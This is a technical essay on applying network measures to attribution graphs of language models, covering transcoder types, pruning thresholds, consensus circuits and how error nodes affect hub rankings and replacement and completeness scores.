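The cross-layer version is easier to read, but it may leave out steps the model takes. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model computes "Texas" in layer 5 and uses it to compute "Austin" in layer 9. A cross-layer feature that detects Dallas in this kind of question could write "Texas" into layer 5's output and "Austin" into layer 9's. The graph would then show no edge from Texas to Austin, even though the reconstruction would be perfect.

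The training penalty even favours this shortcut. For each active feature, it is proportional to tanh(c × decoder size × activation), where c is a constant and the decoder size is the length of all the feature's decoders joined into one vector. If c and all activations are 1, the tanh terms for two separate features with decoders of length 1 add up to 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. A single feature with both decoders has a joint length of √2, so its term is tanh(√2), or about 0.89.

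However, a shortcut needs its own feature for each combination of city and question. Even a large transcoder has a limited number of features, so a shared "Texas" feature may still be a better use of them. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that if the transcoder lacks one feature in a long chain, the chain can't be traced back to the input. But they concede the main point. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph doesn't. If the original model also reinforces them this way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

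In their perturbation tests, though, per-layer transcoders were not clearly more faithful. The two types matched the direction of the original model's responses about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer after a change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors built up slightly faster. So it seems unsafe to treat either type's graph as the true one, and a claim about path lengths or hubs is stronger if it holds in both.

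### Tests against the original model

The most direct test of the graphs compares influence with the effect of removing a feature. Influence is the summed strength of all paths from one feature to another. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between influence and the measured change was 0.72. Spearman correlations compare rankings, so the result supports ranking pairs of features by influence more than using the exact values.

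Part of this agreement is built in. When attention patterns are fixed, as they were in these interventions, one feature's direct effect on another almost has to match the edge between them, because both come from the same linear weights. Agreement on indirect effects is more informative. If A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will more or less automatically inhibit B, but it may not inhibit C.

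The researchers also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same small change in it and in the original model, then comparing the responses layer by layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Agreement got worse with each further layer. The local model reproduced the size of the response much less accurately than its direction, possibly because its normalisation denominators are frozen.

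Long paths are therefore less trustworthy than short ones, which affects some network measures more than others. A feature's degree depends only on its direct edges, but its betweenness or its influence on the output may depend on paths that cross many layers.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested individual explanations by changing groups of features and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has separate routes for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change an answer, so they had to push the features to negative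 multiples of their normal values. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

Goodfire's replication used the year task from the ACDC tests, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it. The attribution graph also contained features that fire before larger numbers. But the top-ranked input to the "18" output favoured large numbers whatever the starting year, and could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only for starting years between 06 and 14. Other starting years may well have their own narrow features. If so, changing the date in the prompt would replace some of the graph's nodes even though the task is the same.

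### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. For some prompts this makes the graph useless. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show how the attention heads found the word that followed the earlier "Aunt".

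Graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku answers a question about the end of World War II with option B, 1945, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Even in the "DAG" example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by changing where heads attend.

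Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supply much of the missing part. A head's attention score is the product of a query from the receiving token and a key from the supplying token. If both are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

contribution = a(i) × a(j) × (v(i)ᵀ W v(j)),

where i is a feature at the query token, j is a feature at the key token, v(i) and v(j) are their vectors, and W is the head's query–key matrix. Further terms cover biases and reconstruction errors. For each edge between features, the method also calculates how much of the edge each head carried.

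This explains the "Sally" case fairly well. One set of heads moves information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally", because features for first names in the query match features for titles in the key. Later heads, at the second "Aunt", attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attend more to tokens with active "correct answer" features. Most of what produces those features was in error nodes, so that explanation is still incomplete.

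One of their examples shows why node-to-node edges aren't always enough. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, strong edges run from fairly similar features on "banana" to the features that determine the answer. The heads carrying those edges differ more clearly, with one set attending when the colour fits the object and another when it doesn't. A graph without heads would show little difference between the two cases before the features that determine the answer.

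This extra detail requires tracking routes through attention heads, and the number of possible routes between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which learn features that reconstruct the residual stream, and drew edges only between adjacent layers. As a result, edges that pass through an MLP layer are no longer linear, and the weights may be accurate only very close to the prompt being studied. Every full path from input to output also has the same number of steps, so an analyst learns nothing from path length.

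The query–key terms are also awkward for network analysis because each one links a pair of features to a head, while an edge in an ordinary graph joins only two nodes. Another option is to make attention features into nodes. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) trains separate transcoders for the query–key part of attention, the value part and the MLP layers in GPT-2. Kamath and colleagues had also tried replacing attention, but errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graph.

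### Neurons as nodes

Another way to avoid reconstruction errors is to build the graph from the model's own neurons. If the graph includes all of them, it needs no error nodes, because their outputs add up to exactly what the MLP layer produces. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A per-layer transcoder feature does the same, so the source node's part of the edge formula still applies.

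It carries over less well to the neurons that receive edges. In many current models, a neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the results. Its activation is therefore not a plain sum of incoming edges, so researchers have to use an estimate such as the modified gradient in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried building graphs from strongly active neurons, but both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on their measures of interpretability and reconstruction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits.

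The case for neurons became much stronger in late 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output rather than what makes them fire. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

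For a network analyst, the number of active nodes may be a bigger obstacle than interpreting them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). That still leaves 320 neurons per layer on each token, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). By comparison, the cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer research model averages 88 active features per token across all layers combined.

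The gap may grow with model size. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when each was allowed a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Facts are also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Neuron graphs should probably have more nodes with weaker individual effects, and so depend even more on pruning.

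### Public tools and models

The main public program is *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which builds attribution graphs from trained transcoders. People can also use it without installing anything through Neuronpedia, a website where Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have described replications and extensions of the method. Version 0.5.0 supports these models:

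| Model | Sizes (parameters) | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | Yes | Yes, in two sizes |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | Yes | No |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | No | Yes |

Only the two small models at the top of this list have both kinds of transcoder, so an analyst can use only those two to check whether a hub remains a hub when the transcoder type changes. By default, the program also limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes and to the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. On a long prompt, the node limit can cut off part of the graph before pruning begins.

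Training a new cross-layer transcoder takes modest compute for a small model, but the requirement rises steeply with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. Improvements may increasingly have to come from outside Anthropic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from trying to decompose models completely and towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

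## What does the pruning threshold change?

The pruning threshold sets how many nodes and edges remain in an attribution graph, so it affects nearly every network measure computed from it. Pruning can cut the last route from the prompt to the output, or make one feature look like a bottleneck by removing the routes around it. The usual thresholds, which researchers chose to make graphs readable, are a poor default for network analysis.

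### How the algorithm ranks nodes

Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output, which they calculate as follows:

1. Write the graph as a matrix A, in which row t, column s holds the weight of the edge from s to t.
2. Replace every weight with its absolute value.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1.
4. Compute B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

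After step 3, each entry of A is the share of t's input that comes from s. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A² holds the summed strengths of all two-edge paths, A³ those of all three-edge paths, and B those of paths of every length. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of B. If there are several output nodes, the method averages their rows, weighting each by its token's probability.

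The graph has no loops, so every term in the series beyond the length of the longest path is zero. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method in a small simulation, confirms this for a graph with 306 active nodes in eight layers. The matrix inverse therefore gives the exact sum of the series.

Steps 2 and 3 both discard information. After step 2, a feature that raises the output along one route and lowers it equally along another gets a high influence, although its net effect is zero. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but that removes inhibition from the ranking entirely. Step 3 makes edges into different features comparable, which raw weights are not, but it also gives weakly and strongly driven features the same total input of 1.

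Ameisen and colleagues found some evidence that influence identifies the features that matter. They switched features off one at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved. A feature's influence tracked the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and its activation tracked it worst. This supports ranking features by influence, but it doesn't establish where to set the pruning threshold.

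The published pseudocode appears to omit a transpose. It multiplies B by p, the vector of output probabilities. Since the rows of B represent targets, Bp gives the influence of the outputs on each node, which is zero because outputs send no edges. Implementations should follow the written description instead, which corresponds to Bᵀp.

### The two cuts

The algorithm first cuts nodes. It sorts them by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total, by default 0.8. It then rescales the inputs of the surviving nodes to sum to 1 again, recalculates influence, and scores each edge:

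edge score = (share of the target's input) × (influence of the target).

For an edge into an output node, the score uses the output's probability instead of its influence. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 0.98 of the total score. For both cuts, a higher threshold keeps more of the graph.

The program *circuit-tracer* uses the same algorithm, and its command-line defaults are also 0.8 and 0.98. But the code example in the paper that introduced *circuit-tracer* sets the edge cut to 0.95. A study therefore needs to state both numbers, because naming the program is not enough to identify the pruning.

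### A six-node example

Suppose a graph has a token e, an error node r, three features a, b and c, and an output y. The output gets 0.7 of its input from c, 0.2 from b and 0.1 from r. The table gives the inputs of the other nodes and their influence on y, in order of rank.

| Node | Inputs | Influence on y | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | a 0.6, b 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| e | None | 0.66 | 0.52 |
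| b | e 0.5, r 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| a | e 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| r | None | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Feature b, for instance, has a direct edge of 0.2 to the output and a route through c with a strength of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, for a total of 0.48. The token reaches the output with a strength of 0.42 through a and 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24 through b.

A node cut at 0.8 keeps c, e and b, and drops a and r. A cut at 0.7 also drops b. The token e and the edge from c to y remain, but no path connects e to y. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* lists severed paths among the faults of ad hoc pruning. It proposes a single global threshold on each edge's marginal contribution and a statistical test to limit false discoveries.

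The cut at 0.8 also makes b look like a bottleneck, an error that is harder to spot. In the full graph, 64% of the token's influence goes through a. The algorithm still drops a before b, because b has two routes to the output and a has only one. In the pruned graph, every route from the token passes through b, even though most of the token's influence originally bypassed it.

The share of the output that the pruned graph explains can also be much smaller than the threshold. All influence on y starts at either e or r, whose influences of 0.66 and 0.34 add up to 1, but the routes that survive the cut at 0.8 carry only 0.24. The share and the threshold differ so much because the algorithm adds up the influences of all the nodes, which counts a long path once for every node on it. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as shares of influence only "very roughly speaking". Real graphs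 have many parallel routes and probably lose much less than this one.

Once r is gone, the rescaling before the edge cut makes b appear to get all its input from e, and e's influence rises from 0.66 to 1. An analyst who wants weighted measures should therefore take the weights from the unpruned graph and use the pruned graph only to choose which nodes and edges to include. In this example, all four remaining edges survive the edge cut at a threshold of 0.98, but a threshold of 0.9 would remove the edge from b to y.

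Small differences between implementations also affect which nodes survive here, though one node more or less hardly matters in a graph of hundreds. The pseudocode drops the node that takes the running total past the threshold, but keeps the edge that does so. If it kept that node as well, node a would survive the cut at 0.8 and node b the cut at 0.7.

A bigger difference between programs is which node types they always keep. Output nodes need an exemption because they have no influence on themselves, so the node cut would otherwise delete them. In the example, exempting tokens would change nothing, but exempting error nodes would bring back r. In a real graph, exempt tokens can remain with few or no edges, which lowers the mean degree and density. A study should report which types it exempted.

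### How quickly the graph shrinks

Ameisen and colleagues published results for a range of pruning thresholds on one acronym prompt. Completeness measures how much of the input to influential nodes the graph still accounts for, counting removed nodes as errors.

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

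Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes 77% of the nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. This is a good tradeoff for someone who has to read the graph, but less good for a network analyst, because the top ten hubs would make up 4% of the nodes at 0.95 and 37% at 0.7.

These numbers also show no natural place to stop pruning. Each step cuts the node count by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5, and completeness keeps falling. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand, to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph a manageable size.

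Pruning with the default settings typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, though the exact factors depend on the length of the prompt. Mean degree is 2E/N for a graph with N nodes and E edges, so it falls by a factor of about 500/10 = 50. Density is roughly 2E/N², so it falls by a factor of about 500/10² = 5.

For example, a graph with 3,000 nodes and 3 million edges would shrink to 300 nodes and 6,000 edges. The mean degree would fall from 2,000 to 40, and the density from 0.67 to 0.13. An average of 40 connections per feature would therefore mostly reflect the pruning.

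For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes select nodes while building the graph instead of computing the full graph first. They work backwards from the output. At each step they estimate which nodes have the most influence and compute incoming edges only for those, until they reach a target number of nodes. The resulting graph has no unpruned version to compare it with.

### Hubs selected in advance

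The node cut selects nodes by their influence on the output, and influence is itself a measure of centrality. It closely resembles Katz centrality, a standard network measure that also adds up paths of every length. Pruning by influence therefore removes most of the nodes that would have scored low on centrality, so the nodes that remain are likely to be central in some sense.

Pruning removes some real hubs. Suppose a feature for legal language excites 200 other features, but none of them affects the next token on this prompt. The feature is a hub of the full graph by degree, but its influence on the output is close to zero, so it is pruned. It might survive in a graph built for a different output token. Which features are hubs in a pruned graph therefore depends on the output chosen.

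The edge cut adds a second bias, because an edge's score depends on the influence of its target. Suppose two features each receive 100 equal inputs. The first has an influence of 0.5, so each of its incoming edges scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The second has an influence of 0.05, so its edges score 0.0005. If the cut-off falls between these scores, the first feature keeps all 100 incoming edges and the second keeps none. The first is now a hub, even though both had the same in-degree before pruning. This should favour features close to the output, since influence reaches them undiluted.

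An analyst can reduce the problem by using weighted measures on the unpruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues did this when they compared average path lengths across transcoder types on a set of pretraining prompts. Strength and influence also work on the unpruned graph, but degree and the k-core don't, because almost every pair of nodes that could have an edge has one, however weak. For those two measures, an analyst can make pruning part of the null model by pruning random graphs with the same rule and checking whether the real graph's hubs still stand out.

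### Keeping only what survives every setting

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) treats the choice of threshold as a source of uncertainty. It computes one attribution graph, prunes it with several pairs of node and edge thresholds, and gives each edge a stability score, the fraction of pairs under which the edge survives. Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls this circuit a core, but like the "minimal core" of Kervadec and colleagues, it need not be densely connected.

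The main demonstration uses three settings on the prompt "The capital of France is". Parekh reports the edge counts for all three graphs, but a node count only for the smallest, which has 61 nodes. The other node counts in the table are estimates based on the reported overlaps between the node sets, and they assume that each larger graph contains the smaller ones.

| Node cut, edge cut | Edges | Nodes | Mean degree | Density |
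|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.95 | 625 | 61 | 20 | 0.34 |
| 0.8, 0.98 | 6,917 | About 200 | About 70 | About 0.3 |
| 0.9, 0.99 | 25,478 | About 380 | About 130 | About 0.35 |

Mean degree changes more than sixfold across these settings, while density stays at about a third. An analyst who checked only density might conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

The consensus circuit has 625 edges, as many as the smallest graph, and the union of all three graphs has 25,478, as many as the largest. The three graphs are therefore nested, and the consensus is the graph from the lowest thresholds. When one setting is left out at a time, the consensus grows to 6,917 edges without the lowest thresholds and doesn't change without either of the others. The lowest setting therefore determines the consensus completely, although Parekh concludes that no single strict setting drives it. The paper's inconsistent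 use of "loose" and "strict" makes this harder to see. The 625-edge graph is labeled "loose" in one place, but elsewhere "looser" refers to thresholds that keep more edges.

Nesting also means that the low overlap between settings comes from how many edges each one keeps, not from differences in how they rank edges. Parekh measures overlap as the number of edges two graphs share, divided by the number that appear in either, and the average over the three pairs is 0.13. For nested graphs, this measure equals the smaller edge count divided by the larger, and 625/6,917, 625/25,478 and 6,917/25,478 average 0.13.

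Settings that are not nested make a better test. Parekh also pruned the same graph at 25 settings, combining five node cuts from 0.6 to 0.95 with five edge cuts from 0.95 to 0.99. One of these settings gave the smallest graph, with 625 edges, but only 180 edges survive all 25. The other 445 edges of that graph therefore disappear at some higher setting. This can happen when a high node cut is paired with a low edge cut, because the added nodes can push out edges that a smaller graph would have kept.

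The size of the consensus relative to the union also depends on the settings. Parekh describes the consensus as about 40 times smaller than the union, based on the three nested settings (25,478/625). For the grid of 25 settings, the ratio is at least 140, because the union must contain the 25,478 edges that one of those settings keeps. The abstract of the ICML version of *CIRCUS* gives 28, possibly because it uses different settings. None of these ratios is a property of the model, and a study can make its consensus circuit look more compact by trying more extreme settings.

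Parekh reports that the 625-edge consensus retains 78% of the full graph's influence, compared with 73% for the 625 highest-scoring edges in the union. The ICML abstract gives 86% for the retained influence. These shares may be too high, because the earlier version rescales inputs to sum to 1 within the smaller graph. In the six-node example, the graph left by the 0.8 cut retains 107% of the influence with this rescaling and 55% with the original weights.

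The best evidence that the consensus circuit affects the model's output comes from patching. On 20 prompts, Parekh zeroed the residual stream at a random half of all (layer, token position) pairs, then restored some of these locations from a normal run. Restoring locations that contained consensus nodes raised the correct token's logit by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random locations and 1.6 for locations outside the consensus with a similar mix of layers and positions. Restoring consensus locations raised the logit more than restoring the matched ones on 17 of the 20 prompts (p = 0.0026).

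The result was much weaker when Parekh used activations from another prompt instead of zeros. The consensus still did better on average, with a gain of 7.3 against 3.5 for random places and 0.4 for matched ones. But it beat random places on only 12 of the 20 prompts and matched ones on only 13, which could easily be chance. Both versions of the test also restore the whole residual stream at each place, so they provide little evidence about individual edges. That limits their value for network analysis, where the edges determine which nodes count as hubs.

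Parekh tested only two small models on short completions. The paper notes that stability measures agreement between settings rather than causal correctness. The experiments also vary only the thresholds, but a different set of transcoders could change the graph before any pruning.

Even so, stability scores are useful because they show what a single threshold leaves out. In the three-setting run, 73% of the edges appeared in only one graph. Parekh classes 6,214 edges as contingent, meaning they appeared in only one or two of the three graphs but had a large influence. Together they carried 45% of the total influence. A hub whose connections are mostly contingent is a weaker finding than one whose connections appear in all three graphs.

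### Fixed threshold, fixed density or a full sweep

To compare graphs from different prompts or models, an analyst can use the same threshold for all of them, match their densities, or repeat the analysis over a range of thresholds. Brain researchers face the same choice when they build graphs whose edges are correlations between brain regions. A common rule keeps every correlation above a fixed value. People with weaker correlations overall then get fewer edges, and their graphs may look more modular even if the pattern of connections is the same. Keeping the strongest 10% of each person's edges gives everyone the same number, but it includes weaker and noisier edges for people whose correlations are low.

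The default pruning threshold for attribution graphs keeps a fixed share of the total influence, rather than setting a minimum strength or a target density. If 100 nodes have equal influence, a threshold of 0.8 keeps 80 of them, but if 10 of the 100 hold 80% of the influence, it keeps only those 10. The size of the pruned graph therefore depends on how concentrated the influence is. An analyst who prunes two graphs to the same size or density loses this information, but if the graphs differ in size, differences in their degree or modularity may be due to size alone.

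Density matching works best when all the graphs have the same nodes, as they do when brain researchers divide every brain into the same regions. Component graphs of one model also start from a fixed set of nodes, so taking the same number of top-scoring edges from each is a form of density matching. It works less well for attribution graphs, which have different nodes for every prompt.

Suppose pruning leaves one prompt with 40 nodes and 300 edges, and another with 120 nodes and 1,200 edges. Their densities are 0.38 and 0.17. To match them, the analyst can cut the smaller graph to its 131 strongest edges. But its mean degree is then 6.6, compared with 20 for the larger graph, so a hub defined as a node with at least 15 edges would be rare in the smaller graph and common in the larger one. Taking the same number of the most influential nodes from each graph before matching their densities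 solves this, but it may remove nodes that matter on the longer or more complicated prompt.

Rubinov and Sporns advise sweeping over many thresholds, and their advice applies at least as strongly here. A sweep takes little extra compute because every setting reuses the same attribution run. The node and edge cuts have different effects, so a grid like the one with 25 settings is better than raising both cuts together, which tends to produce nested graphs. The analyst can then plot each measure against the number of nodes or the density and see whether two prompts keep the same order throughout. An average over the whole range is less informative because it can hide a reversal in that order.

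A sweep helps identify hubs by showing each node's rank at every setting. A feature that is among the top 5% by degree in 24 of 25 graphs is a much better candidate than one that ranks first at the default setting but is absent at 0.7. But a sweep can't remove the selection effect, since every setting ranks nodes by the same measure of influence. To test for that effect, the analyst has to select nodes differently, for instance by activation or by influence on a different output token, and see whether the same hubs appear.

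## How should error nodes be treated?

Network analysts should usually leave error nodes out of hub rankings, keep the original weights of the other edges, and report how much of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. An error node holds everything the transcoder features did not reconstruct at one layer and token, so it is not a single part of the model the way a feature is. But deleting error nodes without comment hides how much of the computation the graph leaves unexplained, which in some graphs is most of it.

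### What an error node contains

The error is the MLP layer's true output vector minus the output the features predict. Each layer has one output to predict at each token, so the graph has one error node per layer and token. This also holds for cross-layer transcoders, in which features from several layers contribute to the same prediction. The 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLP layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 170 error nodes. At 88 active features per token, the graph would also have about 880 feature nodes, so error nodes would make up about 16% of it before pruning.

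Suppose an MLP layer's true output is (2.0, 1.0) and the features predict (1.7, 1.2). The error is the difference, (0.3, −0.2), because the features understate the first entry by 0.3 and overstate the second by 0.2. If a later feature has the encoder vector (0.4, 0.2) and the error reaches it unchanged, the edge from the error node to that feature has weight 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08.

Error nodes have no incoming edges because the local replacement model treats each error as a constant. An error is the difference between a nonlinear MLP layer's output and the replacement model's approximation of it, so it can't be split into contributions from earlier nodes the way a feature's input can. In the original model, the error would change if earlier activations changed, so the missing edges are a limitation of the method and don't mean that the error has no causes.

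### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

Error nodes predate attribution graphs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used them in graphs of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and wrote each activation as a sum of features plus an error. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance. With the errors included as nodes, the graph accounted for the whole activation.

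Error nodes in these graphs can have incoming edges, unlike those in attribution graphs, and this difference matters for network measures. Marks and colleagues estimated edges from gradients, much as EAP-IG does, and gradients can also measure how an error depends on earlier nodes.

They also tested removing the errors on sentences where the model has to match a verb to its subject. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage. Removing a few important features destroyed performance even with all the errors in place, so the errors alone were not sufficient for the task.

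Error nodes tended to account for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better autoencoders, and Marks and colleagues suggested using this share to judge autoencoders. The replacement score, introduced a year later, applies much the same idea to attribution graphs.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. Both are based on the influence values that the pruning algorithm uses. The first is

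replacement score = T / (T + E),

where T is the total influence of the tokens on the output and E is the total influence of the error nodes. Every path to the output can be traced back to a token or an error node, so the score is the share of influence that starts in the prompt. If the output nodes' probabilities add up to 1, so do T and E, and the score is simply T. If the graph covers only 95% of the probability, the division is necessary.

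The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node that receives edges, it takes the share of input that does not come directly from error nodes, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence:

completeness score = Σ (non-error share of t's input × influence of t) / Σ (influence of t).

An output node counts with its probability instead of its influence. In the six-node example from the previous section, the error node r supplies 0.1 of the output's input and 0.5 of b's:

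| Node | Influence | Share of input from r | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| y (output) | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| c | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| a | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.60 | | 0.34 |

The token's influence is 0.66 and r's is 0.34, so the replacement score is 0.66. The completeness score is 1 − 0.34/2.60, or about 0.87. A program that also included the token and r in the average would get 0.91, because neither has any input from an error. A study that reports completeness should therefore specify which nodes it averages over.

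The two totals in the table also show how the scores are related. The 0.34 is the influence of r, and the 2.60 is the average length of all paths to the output, including those that start at r. When the output probabilities add up to 1,

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / (average path length).

Completeness is therefore never lower than replacement, and longer paths widen the gap between them. This helps to explain a pair of results that Ameisen and colleagues published for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone":

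| Transcoder type | Replacement | Completeness | Average path length implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | About 2.0 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | About 2.9 |

The two graphs have almost the same completeness scores, but error nodes are the source of 63% of the influence in the per-layer graph and only 39% in the cross-layer graph. Both graphs lose a similar share to errors at each step, but the per-layer graph has more steps. The replacement score is the better guide for claims about whole paths from the prompt to the output, while completeness is more relevant to local measures such as the strength of a feature's incoming edges.

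Pruning changes both the replacement score and the completeness score if the analyst counts removed nodes as errors. When Lindsey and colleagues remove a feature, they add its outgoing contributions to those of the error node at the same layer and token. In the six-node example, the default node cut removes feature a, which supplied 0.6 of c's input. Counting that input as error lowers the replacement score from 0.66 to 0.24 and the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.65.

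This procedure adds the contributions before taking absolute values, so pruning a feature can make a target appear better explained. Suppose a target gets +0.3 from a feature, −0.2 from the error node at the same place, and 1.0 from elsewhere. Errors make up 13% of its absolute input. If the analyst prunes the feature, the combined error contribution is +0.1, or 9% of the input.

### When errors hide the mechanism

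Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the graph is almost useless. The prompt asks for an Office macro that searches for passwords, but scrambled spelling and random capitals disguise the request. The model refuses, but nearly all the nodes at the disguised tokens are error nodes, so the graph shows refusal features at the end of the prompt but not what activated them. The transcoder probably reconstructs such text badly because it differs so much from ordinary text.

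Network measures of this graph would describe little more than the last stage of the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that "in many cases" error nodes are too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits. A study that compares hubs across prompts should therefore report each prompt's replacement score, since an average could hide a few graphs that explain very little.

Reducing the reconstruction error usually helps, but not always. In GPT-2 small, Lindsey and colleagues found that lower error went with higher replacement scores within each type of transcoder, but the relationship differed between types. For example, adding a skip connection (a direct linear route from an MLP layer's input to its predicted output) lowered the reconstruction error but gave worse replacement scores at any given level of error. They suspect that skip connections pass on errors from earlier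 layers.

A transcoder that matches the model's output better doesn't necessarily give a better graph. In another experiment, they fine-tuned transcoders to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the unexplained share of the variance hardly changed (0.226 to 0.23), but the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

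A more promising way to reduce the influence of errors is to let more features be active and prune the graph afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that transcoders should have roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features per token as the analyst wants in the final graph.

### Are the errors structured or noise?

Error nodes seem to contain a mixture of two kinds of error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits a sparse autoencoder's error into a part that a linear function of the original activation can predict, and a remainder that it can't. The linear part is roughly half of the error. In errors from layer 20 of a Gemma model, a new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and learned less interpretable features than one trained on the linear part.

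The length of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activations than the lengths of other components. The paper takes this as a sign that the nonlinear part contains fewer features the autoencoder has yet to learn. If so, a larger autoencoder should recover some of the linear part but less of the nonlinear part, which may come from the autoencoder's own mistakes.

This result may not carry over exactly to attribution graphs, because transcoders have a different task from autoencoders and can fail in different ways. But the transcoder results are compatible with it. Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features raised the replacement and completeness scores, with diminishing returns, and they attribute part of the error to concepts the transcoder has no feature for.

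The damage from deleting errors is weaker evidence that the errors have structure. A model may fail without its residual-stream errors because they carry information it needs, or because the reconstructed activations are unlike those it normally processes. The experiments by Marks and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations.

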